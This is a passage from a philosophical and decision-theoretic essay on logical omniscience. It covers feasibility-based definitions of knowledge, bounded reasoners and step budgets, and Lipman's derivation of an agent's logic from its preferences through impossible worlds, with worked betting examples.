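This is a worst-case result about resolution. Atserias and Müller mention that faster search is possible for a restricted form of resolution in which a derived clause must be derived again each time it is used. For stronger systems, the evidence is less direct. *Quantum Automating TC0-Frege Is LWE-Hard* (2024) describes results against automatizability that depend on cryptographic assumptions, and *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) says it is still unknown whether the search problem is NP-hard for an important class of systems between resolution and full Frege systems. So a stronger system can make the proof of the pigeonhole principle much shorter, but this doesn't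 give an efficient way to find short proofs in general.

Limiting an agent to k rounds of inference doesn't measure the work of searching for a proof. An agent that applies every rule in each round finds every proof that fits into k rounds, and dead ends take no extra rounds. But the number of beliefs can become enormous. With only 20 variables there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, different clauses, not counting those that contain both a variable and its negation. To measure the work of search, the modeller has to specify the agent's procedure and count every operation, including the useless ones. Each inference then takes a definite number of operations for that agent, but the number depends on details such as the order in which the agent tries its rules.

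### A definition of omniscience by feasible proof

In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (2009), Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets use these ideas to define logical omniscience. Their test applies to a formal theory of knowledge. Let A be a statement of the form "F is known". The theory is free of omniscience, in the strong sense, if an algorithm can take any valid A and construct a proof of F in time polynomial in the length of A. The weak version requires only that F have a proof of length polynomial in the length of A.

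On this view, a theory goes wrong when it credits the agent with knowing F although no feasible reasoning leads to F. Standard epistemic logic does this. Its formula for "F is known" is one symbol longer than F and is valid whenever F is. If the logic passed the strong test, some method would prove every tautology in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. If it passed the weak test, every tautology would have a polynomial-size proof, which would settle Cook and Reckhow's question in a way most theorists do not expect.

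*Justification logic* replaces "F is known" with "t is a justification for F", where t is a term that records the reasoning. If s justifies "if F then G" and t justifies F, the combined term s·t justifies G. For example, an agent with justifications t for a, s₁ for "if a then b" and s₂ for "if b then c" has the justification s₂·(s₁·t) for c. The term grows with every step, so a conclusion that takes many steps needs a long knowledge statement, and the test allows more time for it. Artemov and Kuznets show that several justification logics pass the strong test, provided the knowledge statement also lists the axioms behind the justification. Without this condition, a single symbol could stand for infinitely many axioms, and the agent could be logically omniscient again.

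The test identifies what is wrong with the standard notation, in which knowledge of a deep theorem can be stated as briefly as knowledge of a trivial one. But it evaluates theories, not what a particular agent knows. Justification logic passes largely because its knowledge statements already contain the reasoning. In the proof system that Artemov and Kuznets construct for the strong test, the statement that t justifies F is itself the proof of F. Finding a suitable t for a given F is a separate problem, and they note that it may not be feasible or even possible. The result also depends on the proof system and on how size is measured. In *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (2014), they warn that the test becomes trivial if every proof is assigned size 1.

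### Single inferences and lookup tables

The terms "polynomial" and "exponential" describe how the resources needed grow across an infinite family of problems, so they don't apply to a single problem. The 10,000th digit of √2 is one fixed digit, and a program that prints it answers the question in one step. Similarly, a program can answer any finite set of questions within a fixed time limit by storing all the answers in a table. We therefore can't use complexity classes to show that a particular inference is too hard for an agent.

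Asymptotic growth rates are a poor guide to the difficulty of even moderately large problems. The number n^20 is larger than 2^n until n reaches 144. For n = 10, the first is a hundred billion billion and the second is 1,024. Buss did not try to find the smallest possible exponent, so his bound is little guide to the real length of a proof for ten holes. An agent could easily complete many exponential computations but never complete some polynomial ones.

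This creates a difficulty for an example that Artemov and Kuznets use to motivate their test. Chess and tic-tac-toe are similar games, but many adults know a strategy that never loses at tic-tac-toe, while nobody has found one for chess. Artemov and Kuznets complain that earlier theories of knowledge cannot represent this difference. However, both games are finite, so a lookup table could in principle solve either one, and hardness results for chess concern versions played on larger and larger boards. They explain the difference by saying that the proof for chess is infeasible with current technology, which is plausible but is a claim about existing machines rather than polynomial bounds.

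The modeller can respond to the lookup table by counting the computation needed to work out its entries and the memory needed to hold them. A table for tic-tac-toe needs at most 3^9 = 19,683 entries, since each of the nine squares is empty or contains one of two marks, whereas a table of all chess positions would not fit into any existing memory. If the modeller fixes the agent's program and stored information before choosing the question, even a single inference takes a definite number of operations. Complexity theory still helps predict how much more computation and memory this agent will need as problems get larger.

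One might also object that a table provides answers without understanding. Artemov and Kuznets say this about a child who has learned a winning or drawing strategy by rote, trusting a teacher without working out why the strategy is safe. The objection matters for a theory of knowledge, but less for a theory of choice, since the child makes the same moves as someone who understands the game.

### Wording, memory and training

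Consider a game in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. It looks harder than tic-tac-toe, but it is the same game. Arrange the numbers like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal of the square adds up to 15, and no other three of its numbers do. A player who knows this square can put marks on it and use a familiar strategy. Training can have an even larger effect. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) without trying any primes.

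Christopher Cherniak made this kind of variation central to his theory of rationality. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), he requires a rational agent to make some, but not all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that appear useful to it. Specifying which ones requires a *feasibility ordering*, which ranks inferences by how hard they are for the agent. For people, modus ponens is among the easiest, and inferences with several layers of "all" and "some" are harder. Cherniak treats the ordering as a matter of psychology and allows that a different kind of creature could have a very different one.

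A feasibility ordering with a cut-off can reproduce the chain reasoner by placing the inferences from a to b and from b to c below the cut-off and the inference from a to c above it. But an ordering alone has less structure than a count of steps. We cannot work out from the ranks of the two short inferences alone whether the agent can make the long one. The additive law therefore has no counterpart here, because it requires quantities that can be added.

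The difficulty of an inference also varies over time. In one of Cherniak's examples, a man who knows that flames ignite petrol lights a match to see whether his tank is empty. The inference he misses is about as easy as any, but he has not brought the relevant beliefs together. Cherniak explains such lapses by the division between a large long-term memory and a small active one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites George Miller's estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items and later work that puts the number nearer four. People can fit in more by grouping items, such as by remembering "yellow dog" and "red apples" as two items instead of four. Two people with the same rules and beliefs can therefore draw different inferences, and so can one person at different times.

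Cherniak's 1984 paper *Computational Complexity and the Universal Acceptance of Logic* uses complexity theory to argue that it can be rational to rely on quick, fallible methods of reasoning, since a method that always gave the right answer would probably be too slow to use. One of his examples is checking one's beliefs for consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 140 logically independent beliefs, which a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check. It describes the check as a comparison of pairs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The estimate is based on the 2^140 rows in a truth table for 140 variables. Checking pairs would be quick but could miss inconsistencies. In Lipman's example of three envelopes, any two of the statements about them are consistent, but all three together are not.

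Even so, 20 billion years is how long it would take to check every row of a truth table, and other methods may be much faster. For example, if 140 beliefs are about entirely separate subjects and each is consistent on its own, one can see without a truth table that they are consistent together.

Researchers can measure feasibility orderings by giving people inferences to make and recording their errors and response times. A modeller could then use the ordering for a particular group of people, wording and amount of practice. But without a theory of what makes inferences hard, the modeller would need a new measurement for every new inference.

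### One more easy step

Suppose that the modeller has chosen a unit and now has to set the budget. Artemov and Kuznets point out a tension that affects any answer. We expect a rational agent to make simple inferences, but even the most complicated proof consists of simple inferences. This suggests the following argument:

1. A competent agent knows whatever follows from its premises in one easy step.
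2. If it knows whatever follows in n easy steps, it also knows whatever follows in n + 1.
3. So it knows whatever follows in any number of easy steps.

If the easy steps include a complete set of rules, the agent is logically omniscient. The argument has the form of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, although removing all of them does.

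For an agent with a fixed budget of k steps, the second premise is false when n = k. The agent can take any single step, but it can't take all of them within its budget. An agent that has just reached a conclusion can take one more easy step if it still has resources. The premise seems plausible because it resembles this claim, but it omits the condition about resources.

An exact limit is harder to accept for a real person, because nothing seems to explain why someone should manage twenty steps but not twenty-one. Mark Jago, in *The Impossible* (2014) and related papers, replies that the boundary is vague. On his view, a rational but limited agent does miss some trivial consequences of what it knows, but it is never determinate which ones, so we cannot correctly say that the agent fails at a particular easy step. This explains why every instance of the second premise looks right even though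 the general claim is wrong.

Even if it is vague where an agent's reasoning fails, the agent still fails at some easy inference. Jens Christian Bjerring showed in 2013 how hard this is to avoid in a model that uses impossible worlds. Suppose we want to admit worlds that contain only subtle contradictions, which take a long proof to expose, and to exclude worlds that break an easy rule or make an explicit contradiction true. Take a complete world, where every statement is either true or false, and suppose a long proof leads from statements that are true there to an explicit contradiction. The premises are true, and the last line must be false because we excluded worlds where an explicit contradiction is true. The first false line in the proof follows by one easy step from lines that are true, so the world breaks an easy rule. Therefore, no complete world contains only subtle contradictions.

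This argument does not apply to incomplete worlds, where a line can be neither true nor false. But at such a world, an easy step may have true premises and an undecided conclusion. An agent who considers this world possible may then know the premises without knowing the conclusion. Jago accepts this kind of failure and calls it indeterminate. In Bjerring and Skipper's logic, by contrast, the agent can make every easy step but may not have made it yet.

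For most modelling purposes, it is enough to treat the budget as a parameter and check whether changing it changes the conclusions. A sharp limit of twenty steps is acceptable if nineteen or twenty-one would give the same result. Polynomial time avoids a sharp limit, because a polynomial number of steps plus one is still polynomial, and this also makes the bound transitive. But then the second premise is true at every stage, and the bound never excludes any particular inference.

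### Deciding how to decide

A student has five minutes to find out whether 8,051 is prime. She could divide it by small primes or try to write it as a difference of two squares. Comparing the two methods uses some of the five minutes, so she might first consider how long to spend on the comparison, but that takes time too. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes this regress of decisions about decisions as a paradox.

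The regress is a practical problem because an agent who had to settle every level before acting would never act. It is also a problem for theorists. One complaint about their models is that they assume a limited agent manages its own limits optimally, and replying that the agent uses the best procedure for choosing a procedure only moves the difficulty up a level.

Any model that stops at a finite level leaves the choice at the next level unexplained. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, addresses this problem for theorists by continuing the regress transfinitely, past all the finite levels. He shows that the result, properly interpreted, models how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its perceptions. No further option for thinking remains outside the model, so the agent must choose the option it perceives to be best. Lipman concludes that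 one can consistently assume optimal choice in a model of limited rationality.

In the model, the agent is optimal only in the sense that it does what it perceives to be best. It may be wrong about which option is best and about whether more thinking would help. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves open how a limited agent could work through infinitely many levels and when a real student will stop comparing methods and begin to calculate.

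The practical problem has a simpler solution, since deliberation can end in a procedure the agent did not choose, such as a habit, a teacher's rule or a time limit in a program. The student may always start with small primes because her school taught her to. We can ask whether this is a good habit, but she doesn't have to answer that before she starts. A fixed rule can also let effort vary with the stakes, as when Savage's guesser thinks harder for a dollar than for a penny.

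### What a modeller can stipulate

A modeller can specify the agent's language, initial beliefs and rules, the order in which it tries the rules, the resources each operation uses, the total resources available and the rule for stopping. Together, these choices determine whether the agent infers B from A, even for a single pair of statements. The dependence on a proof system, the resources used in search, the table of answers, the sharp limit and the regress then cause no trouble within the model.

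Stipulating how much effort each inference takes cannot make the model fit a real person. How easy a person finds an inference depends on wording, memory and training, so only evidence about that person can show whether the modeller has estimated that effort correctly. A result may also reflect an arbitrary choice, such as the size of the budget or the order of the rules. The failure of Cut, however, does not depend on a particular choice of rules or budget when the agent applies all its rules in each round.

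An observer who sees only an agent's choices doesn't know the agent's inference rules, its resource limits or the resources each inference requires. The observer therefore can't stipulate them, and has to use the agent's preferences to work out what it infers.

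## Deriving an agent's logic from its preferences

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many logics for imperfect reasoners. In *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents*, Lipman remarks that none of them is obviously the right one. He proposes that an observer derive the agent's logic from its preferences, just as an observer derives its utilities and subjective probabilities. The result is a *subjective state space*, a set of worlds, some perhaps impossible, that is part of the representation of the preferences.

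This approach avoids Lipman's objections to assuming a large set of impossible worlds from the start. Acts remain functions on the consistent states, so the agent has no new acts to rank. An impossible world enters the model only if it is needed to represent the agent's preferences. The agent needs conditional preferences only for consistent information.

### Information as statements

Logically equivalent announcements correspond to the same event in Savage's framework, so Lipman describes information as statements, which can be formulas or sentences of English. He takes as given a set of statements and a list of which collections of them are consistent. Each consistent collection is an *information set*, something the agent might learn. The list represents correct logic, which the agent may not have mastered. A state of the world is an information set that would become inconsistent if any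 other statement were added. The statements it includes are true in that state and the rest are false. Lipman assumes that there are finitely many states and that every information set is true in at least one of them.

Suppose the only statements are "it is raining", "it is not raining" and "it is raining or it is not". They form six information sets, including the empty one, which represents having learned nothing. An omniscient agent has at most three different rankings of the acts: one for rain, one for no rain and one for no information. An agent who doesn't see that the third statement is trivial could have six.

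Lipman starts with a family of conditional preferences, one ranking for each information set. Each ranking is the one the agent acts on after whatever reasoning it has done, so it reflects the conclusions the agent has missed. The modeller has to know these rankings, but the agent doesn't have to be able to predict them. Savage started with one ranking and derived the conditional preferences from it. Lipman reverses the order because he wants to learn how the agent processes information from how its preferences vary with information. He admits that it is unclear whether anyone could observe enough conditional preferences to test the model conclusively.

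Let S be the set of consistent states, and let S(I) be the set of states in S where every statement in the information set I is true. Ordinary expected utility represents the agent's preferences under every information set with one utility function and one probability on S, conditioning the probability on S(I) when the agent learns I. Logically equivalent information sets have the same S(I), so they must lead to the same preferences. Lipman points out that this problem comes from treating a piece of information as the set of consistent states in which it is true, not from adding utilities across states or from Bayes' rule.

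### Recognized equivalence and the extended representation

Two information sets are *recognized equivalent* if they are logically equivalent and lead the agent to the same preferences. If they are logically equivalent but lead to different preferences, the model must include a world where one is true and the other is not. This cannot happen in any consistent state, so the world has to be impossible.

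An *extended expected utility representation* consists of:

- a set of worlds S*, which includes every consistent state;
- an *act extension* h, which specifies what each act yields at every world in S* and leaves its consequences at the consistent states unchanged;
- a utility function u for consequences;
- a probability on S*.

Let S*(I) be the worlds in S* where every statement in I is true. The representation requires that the agent rank act f at least as high as act g given I exactly when

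E[u(h(f)) | S*(I)] ≥ E[u(h(g)) | S*(I)].

This is the usual formula for expected utility after learning I, except that some of the worlds may be impossible. It applies to every information set that doesn't leave the agent indifferent among all acts. For each such set, the consistent states in S(I) must have positive probability. Otherwise one could put all the probability on impossible worlds, which Lipman notes would make the representation almost trivial.

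The 1999 version also requires that S*(I) and S*(J) be the same set of worlds exactly when the agent recognizes I and J as equivalent. Logical equivalence on the enlarged set of worlds then coincides with the equivalences the agent recognizes.

### A dinner with two guests

A single impossible world is enough to produce a recognizable mistake. *An Axiomatic Approach to the Logical Omniscience Problem* (Lipman 1994), an earlier conference paper, gives an example with two atomic statements, p and q. These have four consistent states, one for each combination of truth values. The example adds a world W, where a statement is true if it is true in at least one of two states: the one where p and q are both true, and the one where p is true and q is false.

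At W, p is true, and so are both q and "not q". But "q and not q" is not true at W, because it is true in neither state. An agent who considers W possible can therefore accept two statements without accepting their conjunction. We cannot use "q" and "not q" to reveal this failure, because they are inconsistent and so do not form an information set. We need two compatible statements that are true at W because of different states.

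Let p mean that Anna is coming to dinner and q that Ben is coming. The statements "if Anna comes, Ben comes" and "if Anna comes, Ben does not come" together imply that Anna is not coming. Both statements are true at W, since the first is true in the state where both guests come and the second is true in the state where only Anna comes. But "Anna is not coming" is not true at W, because Anna comes in both states.

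Suppose the agent is risk-neutral and gives each of the five worlds a probability of one fifth. Suppose also that an act's payoff at W is the average of its payoffs in the two states that make up W. The agent has to choose between $20 and a bet that pays $90 if Anna comes and nothing otherwise. The bet pays $90 at W.

| The agent learns | Worlds that remain | Expected value of the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
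| "Anna is not coming" | The two states without Anna | $0 | $20 |
| The two conditionals, as separate statements | The two states without Anna, and W | $30 | The bet |
| The two conditionals, joined by "and" | The two states without Anna | $0 | $20 |

The three pieces of information are logically equivalent, but the agent takes a worthless bet when it learns the conditionals separately. A bet on Ben has no obvious value at W, where "Ben comes" and "Ben does not come" are both true, so the act extension has to supply one. The averaging rule makes a $90 bet on Ben worth $45 there, but the definition of h would allow $0, $90 or any other amount. It would even allow the bet on Anna to pay nothing at W. Lipman leaves h unrestricted and suggests looking for natural restrictions on it.

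The act extension only partly handles Lipman's own example of the box. The box contains $200 in the example's only consistent state, so the box and a sure $200 are still the same act, and h assigns the same thing to both at every impossible world. The representation can therefore describe an agent who ranks the box differently after two equivalent announcements, but not one who prefers a sure $200 to the box after a single announcement. Lipman suggests defining acts as functions from statements to consequences, which would help because the sure $200 and the box are described by different statements and so could differ as acts. The theorems below concern acts on consistent states, and they fit the dinner example better than the box example.

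### What the representation requires

In the 1994 version, the worlds only have to reproduce the preferences, so a model can include a world that separates two logically equivalent information sets even though the agent has the same preferences given either one. Lipman's first theorem in that paper shows that almost any family of conditional preferences has such a representation if a utility function can represent each ranking separately.

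The freedom of the act extension explains why this version is so permissive. Suppose that there are finitely many statements, and make every information set a world in which only its own statements are true. The worlds where I is true are then I itself and the larger information sets that contain it. Let U_I be any function that represents the agent's ranking given I. Give all the worlds the same probability, measure consequences in units of utility, and choose the consequences at the impossible worlds by the rule

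h(f)(I) = U_I(f) − (the sum of h(f)(J) over all information sets J that contain I and more).

One starts with the largest information sets and works down, so the sum on the right is always known. At the end, the utilities of f over S*(I) add up to U_I(f), so expected utility given I ranks the acts as the agent does. The only difficulty is at the consistent states, where h cannot change the act. The construction requires no assumption about how the agent's preferences given one information set relate to its preferences given another, so we learn hardly anything about how an agent reasons from the fact that it has an extended representation of this kind.

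Requiring the worlds to match recognized equivalences makes the theory much more restrictive. Lipman states the restriction using an *information ordering*. I ranks at least as high as J if I and J are recognized equivalent, or if I is recognized equivalent to I and J together. In the second case, J follows from I, and adding J to I changes no preference, as we would expect if the agent had already inferred J from I. At the dinner, "Anna is not coming" ranks at least as high as the pair of conditionals, because adding them changes no preference. The pair does not rank as high as "Anna is not coming", because adding that statement makes the agent give up the bet.

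Lipman proves that if the worlds match the recognized equivalences, I ranks at least as high as J exactly when S*(I) is a subset of S*(J). So the agent infers J from I exactly when J is true in every world of its subjective state space where I is true. This imposes two conditions on the information ordering:

- *Transitivity*: if I ranks at least as high as J, and J at least as high as K, then I ranks at least as high as K.
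- *Statement-by-statement comparison*: I ranks at least as high as J exactly when it ranks at least as high as each single statement in J.

Transitivity holds because a subset of a subset is a subset. The other condition holds because J is true exactly where all its statements are true. If S*(I) lies inside the set of worlds for each statement in J, it lies inside their intersection, which is S*(J).

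Lipman calls preferences that meet both conditions *consistent*, and he proves that they always have a matching set of worlds. For each information set I, the proof constructs a world from all the statements the agent infers from I. The agent recognizes two information sets as equivalent exactly when they produce the same world. The consistent states are among these worlds because a state already contains everything that follows from it. The impossible worlds therefore record what the agent concludes from each thing it could learn, and most of them are incomplete.

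Both conditions exclude plausible agents. Transitivity rules out agents that stop deducing when a budget runs out, as Lipman acknowledges. Statement-by-statement comparison rules out an agent that needs two hints at once. Suppose a long list of seating rules implies both conditionals about Anna and Ben, but the agent hasn't noticed either. This agent is better at combining statements than the one above. If someone points out only one conditional, the agent still doesn't see that Anna is not coming, and its preferences stay the same. If someone points out both, it realizes she is not coming and gives up the bet. The rules then rank at least as high as each conditional but not as high as the pair. Lipman says an information set should clearly rank at least as high as each part of what it conveys, but he finds the converse, which this agent violates, less compelling.

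The conditions still allow both very good and very bad reasoners. An agent who recognizes every logical equivalence satisfies them, and so does one who recognizes only that each information set is equivalent to itself. This second agent infers only what it has been told, so its information ordering is just inclusion.

The full extended representation also requires that each ranking can be represented by a utility function. Lipman proves that this condition and consistency are necessary, and that they are sufficient if either of two further assumptions holds. One is that the language contains at least one contradiction. We can then give each consistent state a duplicate in which that contradiction is also true. No information set contains a contradiction, so no information distinguishes a state from its duplicate, but h can assign any consequences to the duplicate. This removes the difficulty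 at the consistent states, so even an agent who prefers more money in one state and less in another can have a representation.

The alternative is *weak state independence*, which Lipman considers more economically meaningful. When the agent recognizes that its information settles which state obtains, its preferences must depend only on what each act yields in that state, and the same utility function must apply whichever state it is. The function must also take every real value, so there can be no best or worst consequence.

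### Unions and intersections of states

The general theorems do not restrict the impossible worlds to any familiar kind. But the philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom had already built nonstandard worlds in *The Logic of Inconsistency* (1979) by taking unions and intersections of consistent ones. The world W at the dinner is a union. The intersection of the same two states contains only what is true in both. In the intersection, "Anna is coming" and "Ben is coming or he is not" are true, but neither "Ben is coming" nor "Ben is not coming" is true.

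In his earlier papers, Lipman connects these worlds to three properties of the agent's reasoning. *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents* gives conditions on preferences under which the agent's logic is a version of Rescher and Brandom's. As restrictions on the added worlds, the properties are:

- *Simple inference*: if one statement implies another in ordinary logic, the conclusion is true at every world where the premise is.
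- *Conjunction*: if two statements are true at a world, so is the statement that joins them by "and".
- *Disjunction*: if "A or B" is true at a world, A is true there or B is.

Unions and intersections both satisfy simple inference. Unions also satisfy disjunction but can violate conjunction, as W does, while intersections satisfy conjunction but can violate disjunction. In the intersection described above, for example, it is true that Ben is coming or not coming, but neither alternative is true.

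The 1999 paper proves that simple inference alone corresponds to worlds that are unions of intersections of consistent states. The argument is short if the language excludes contradictions. If a statement A is true at a world, simple inference makes all of A's consequences true there too. These consequences are exactly the statements true in every consistent state where A is true, so they form the intersection of those states. The world is the union of these intersections, one for each statement true there. Conversely, any union of intersections of consistent states satisfies simple inference, because each intersection does.

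Simple inference, which Lipman calls intuitive though not trivial, is very demanding because a single statement can be as long as we like. If someone writes all the rules of a hard logic puzzle as one long sentence, an agent that satisfies simple inference immediately sees the solution. Such an agent can go wrong only by failing to combine separate statements. If it also satisfies conjunction, it can join its premises two at a time into one sentence and then infer anything that follows from that sentence. So an agent with both properties recognizes every logical equivalence, provided that its preferences are consistent in Lipman's sense.

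Lipman shows that, in a language rich enough to describe every set of states, an agent recognizes all logical equivalences exactly when its added worlds are intersections of states. The agent may also have one added world where every statement is true, but this doesn't affect what it infers. An agent's subjective state space can therefore include incomplete worlds even if the agent is logically omniscient.

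Such worlds can instead account for violations of Savage's sure-thing principle. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1/3 to the state "red", 1/6 each to "black" and "yellow", and 1/3 to the intersection of "black" and "yellow". At the intersection, "the ball is black or yellow" is true, but neither "the ball is black" nor "the ball is yellow" is true. The agent is cautious, so h assigns each act, at the intersection, the worse of its consequences in "black" and "yellow".

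| Bet that pays $90 if the ball is | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Red | $30 |
| Black | $15 |
| Red or yellow | $45 |
| Black or yellow | $60 |

The agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but the preference reverses when both bets also pay on yellow, even though the change is the same for both. An expected-utility maximizer with only the three consistent states could not have these preferences. The agent has them because it dislikes bets with unknown odds, which is not a logical mistake. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1994 that a standard model of such preferences amounts to expected utility on an enlarged set of states, and Lipman's theorem generalizes their result. So an observer who needs extra states to represent someone's choices cannot infer from this alone that the person reasons badly.

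### Levesque's logic

Other nonstandard logics can be tested in the same way, by asking which preferences they can represent. *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque 1984) distinguishes the beliefs an agent actually holds from everything that follows from them. Levesque wanted a logic of the beliefs actually held that would avoid the faults of the usual possible-worlds account and be easier to compute with.

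In Levesque's worlds, an atomic statement can be true, false, both or neither. The values of longer statements depend on the values of their parts. "A and B" is true if both parts are true and false if either part is false. "A or B" is true if either part is true and false if both parts are false. "Not A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true. With two atomic statements there are 16 such worlds, of which 4 are ordinary consistent states.

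These worlds may look like Rescher and Brandom's, but they differ in what they make true. All four worlds in this table make p true and leave q unsettled in some way:

| World | Are "q" and "not q" true? | Is "q and not q" true? | Is "q or not q" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union of the states (p, q) and (p, not q) | Both | No | Yes |
| Intersection of the same states | Neither | No | Yes |
| Levesque's world where q is both true and false | Both | Yes | Yes |
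| Levesque's world where q is neither true nor false | Neither | No | No |

Levesque's worlds always obey the rules for conjunction and disjunction, so an agent who isn't logically omniscient must fail at simple inferences. For example, at the last world in the table, p is true but "q or not q" is not, although every statement implies a tautology in ordinary logic. *A Nonstandard Approach to the Logical Omniscience Problem* (Fagin et al., 1995) shows that agents in Levesque's structures are perfect reasoners in a nonstandard logic. These agents are therefore limited in which rules they can use, not in how many steps they can take.

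Lipman finds that Levesque's logic can represent few preferences, because learning a tautology can turn an imperfect reasoner into a perfect one. For example, in a language whose only atomic statements are p and q, an agent's impossible worlds might all have gaps, where p or q is neither true nor false, but no contradictions. If the agent learns "p or not p, and q or not q", it rules out all of these worlds, because the statement is true only where both p and q have a truth value. Only possible worlds remain, so the agent now recognizes every logical equivalence in the language.

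For instance, before learning the tautology, this agent may fail to infer "p and q, or p and not q" from p, because p can be true at a world where q has no truth value, while the disjunction is not. Afterwards it makes this inference and every other valid one. Suppose p means that Anna is coming to dinner and q means that Ben is. The agent then becomes logically omniscient when it learns that each of them either is or isn't coming, although hardly anyone would reason better after being told this.

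If some of the agent's worlds contain contradictions, learning the tautology doesn't make it omniscient. It can still fail to infer q from p and "not p or q", since p may be both true and false at a world where q is only false. But every tautology of ordinary propositional logic is true at every one of Levesque's worlds that has no gaps, even if the world contains contradictions. So once the agent has learned "p or not p, and q or not q", no other tautology about p and q can change its preferences, however long or hard to recognize it is. Levesque's worlds therefore cannot represent the preferences of anyone who still finds some of these tautologies informative.

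An agent with one of Levesque's contradictory worlds can make the same mistake about Anna as the agent with W. At the world where p is true and q is both true and false, both conditionals are true, but "Anna is not coming" is not. If someone joins the conditionals with "and", the agent with W sees that Anna is not coming, but the agent with Levesque's world still doesn't, because the joined statement is also true at that world.

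## Why step-limited inference does not fit a subjective state space

The agents in Levesque's logic lack some rules but can use the others without limit. The chain reasoner, by contrast, stops after one step, so it infers b from a and c from b, but not c from a. Lipman pointed out that no set of worlds, however strange, can reproduce this pattern.

### The argument from inclusion

1. In a state space, an agent infers B from A exactly when B is true in every world where A is true.
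2. If every A-world is a B-world and every B-world is a C-world, then every A-world is a C-world.
3. So the inferences that a state space generates are transitive.
4. The chain reasoner's inferences are not transitive.
5. So no state space generates them.

Adding more impossible worlds does not help, because the argument doesn't assume that the worlds are complete, are consistent, or obey any rule of logic. To keep the agent from inferring c from a, we need a world where a is true and c is not. If b is true in that world, the agent no longer infers c from b, and if b is not true, the agent no longer infers b from a.

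We can still describe what the chain reasoner believes on any one occasion, because *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* assigns each impossible world a set of formulas and puts no logical conditions on that set. A single world where only a and b are true captures what the agent believes after it is told a, and a single world where only b and c are true captures what it believes after it is told b. The problem arises when one set of worlds has to represent both occasions and information can only remove worlds. An agent that is told b has to keep both of these worlds, because b is true in both, but c is true in only one of them, so the agent does not come to believe c.

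An agent is usually told several things at once. For sets of statements, a state space imposes a property called Cut, which says that if an agent can conclude B from a set Γ, then anything it can conclude from Γ and B together it can also conclude from Γ alone. This holds because B is true in every world where all of Γ is true, so adding B to Γ removes no worlds.

A budget can break Cut even when inference between single statements is transitive. Take an agent with a budget of one step and three rules, "from i infer x", "from i infer y" and "from x and y infer z". No single statement other than z leads this agent to z, and its inferences between single statements are transitive, so a set of worlds can match them. But the agent does not infer z when it is told only i, and does infer z when it is told i, x and y. Every i-world in such a set is also an x-world and a y-world, so the same worlds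 remain in both cases and the set cannot represent the difference.

Cut is also sufficient for a state space when combined with reflexivity and monotonicity, at least if there are finitely many statements. The space has a world for each set Γ, where the true statements are the ones the agent infers from Γ. By reflexivity, Γ is true in its own world, so the agent infers from Γ whatever is true in every world where Γ is true. Conversely, if Γ is true in the world for another set Δ, the agent infers all of Γ from Δ. By monotonicity and Cut, it then infers from Δ whatever it infers from Γ, so those statements are true in Δ's world too. Rinaldi and Wessel (2016), in *Extension by Conservation. Sikorski's Theorem*, state a more general theorem for Scott's entailment relations, which lead from a finite set of premises to a finite set of alternatives. Their version allows infinitely many statements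 but needs a form of the axiom of choice.

When there are finitely many statements, any rule-limited agent's inferences can be generated by some state space. But if a step limit ever keeps an agent from a conclusion it would otherwise reach, its inferences violate Cut in at least one case, so no state space generates them.

### The chain reasoner bets

So far this concerns the agent's inferences, which an observer cannot see. To find out whether the problem also appears in its choices, suppose someone draws a whole number from 1 to 80 at random. Let a be "the number is a multiple of 8", b "it is a multiple of 4" and c "it is even". The chain reasoner is risk-neutral. Until it works out whether a statement is true, it keeps its initial probability for that statement, which is 0.5 for c. It can choose between a sure $60 and a bet that pays $100 if the number is even.

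| The agent is told | It then believes | Value of the bet on c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing new | $50 | $60 |
| b | b, c | $100 | The bet |
| a | a, b | $50 | $60 |

When an agent is told a, it is sure of b, and it would prefer a bet that pays $100 if b is true to a guaranteed $99.99. If it had been told b, it would have been just as sure of c. Yet after being told a, it turns down the bet on c and takes the $60.

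Suppose that a probability on some set of worlds represents these choices, and that each bet pays out in exactly the worlds where its statement is true. The agent is sure of c when told b, so the b-worlds without c have probability zero. It is sure of b when told a, so the a-worlds without b also have probability zero. Every a-world without c is in the first group if b is true there and in the second if b is false. The a-worlds without c therefore have probability zero, so an agent told a must value the bet on c at $100, but the chain reasoner values it at $50.

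This contradiction depends on certainty. A penguin is certainly a bird, and an animal known only to be a bird can probably fly, but we can consistently be sure that penguins can't. If an observer sees only that the agent, when told b, prefers the bet on c to $60, the observer learns that the agent thinks c is at least 60% likely, which is not enough. To establish that the agent is sure of c, the observer has to offer sums close to $100.

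The other assumption is that bets pay according to their terms. Lipman's act extension can assign other payoffs at impossible worlds, and a single impossible world is then enough to represent all the choices above:

| World | Probability | Bet on c pays | Bet on b pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of 8, so also of 4 and even | 1/16 | $100 | $100 |
| Multiple of 4 but not of 8 | 2/16 | $100 | $100 |
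| Even but not a multiple of 4 | 5/16 | $100 | $0 |
| Odd | 7/16 | $0 | $0 |
| Impossible: a is true, b and c are not | 1/16 | $0 | $100 |

When the agent is told a, the first and last worlds remain and are equally likely, so the bet on c is worth $50 and the bet on b is worth $100. When it is told b, the first two worlds remain, and the bet on c is worth $100. Without any information, the two bets are worth $50 and $25, as they should be.

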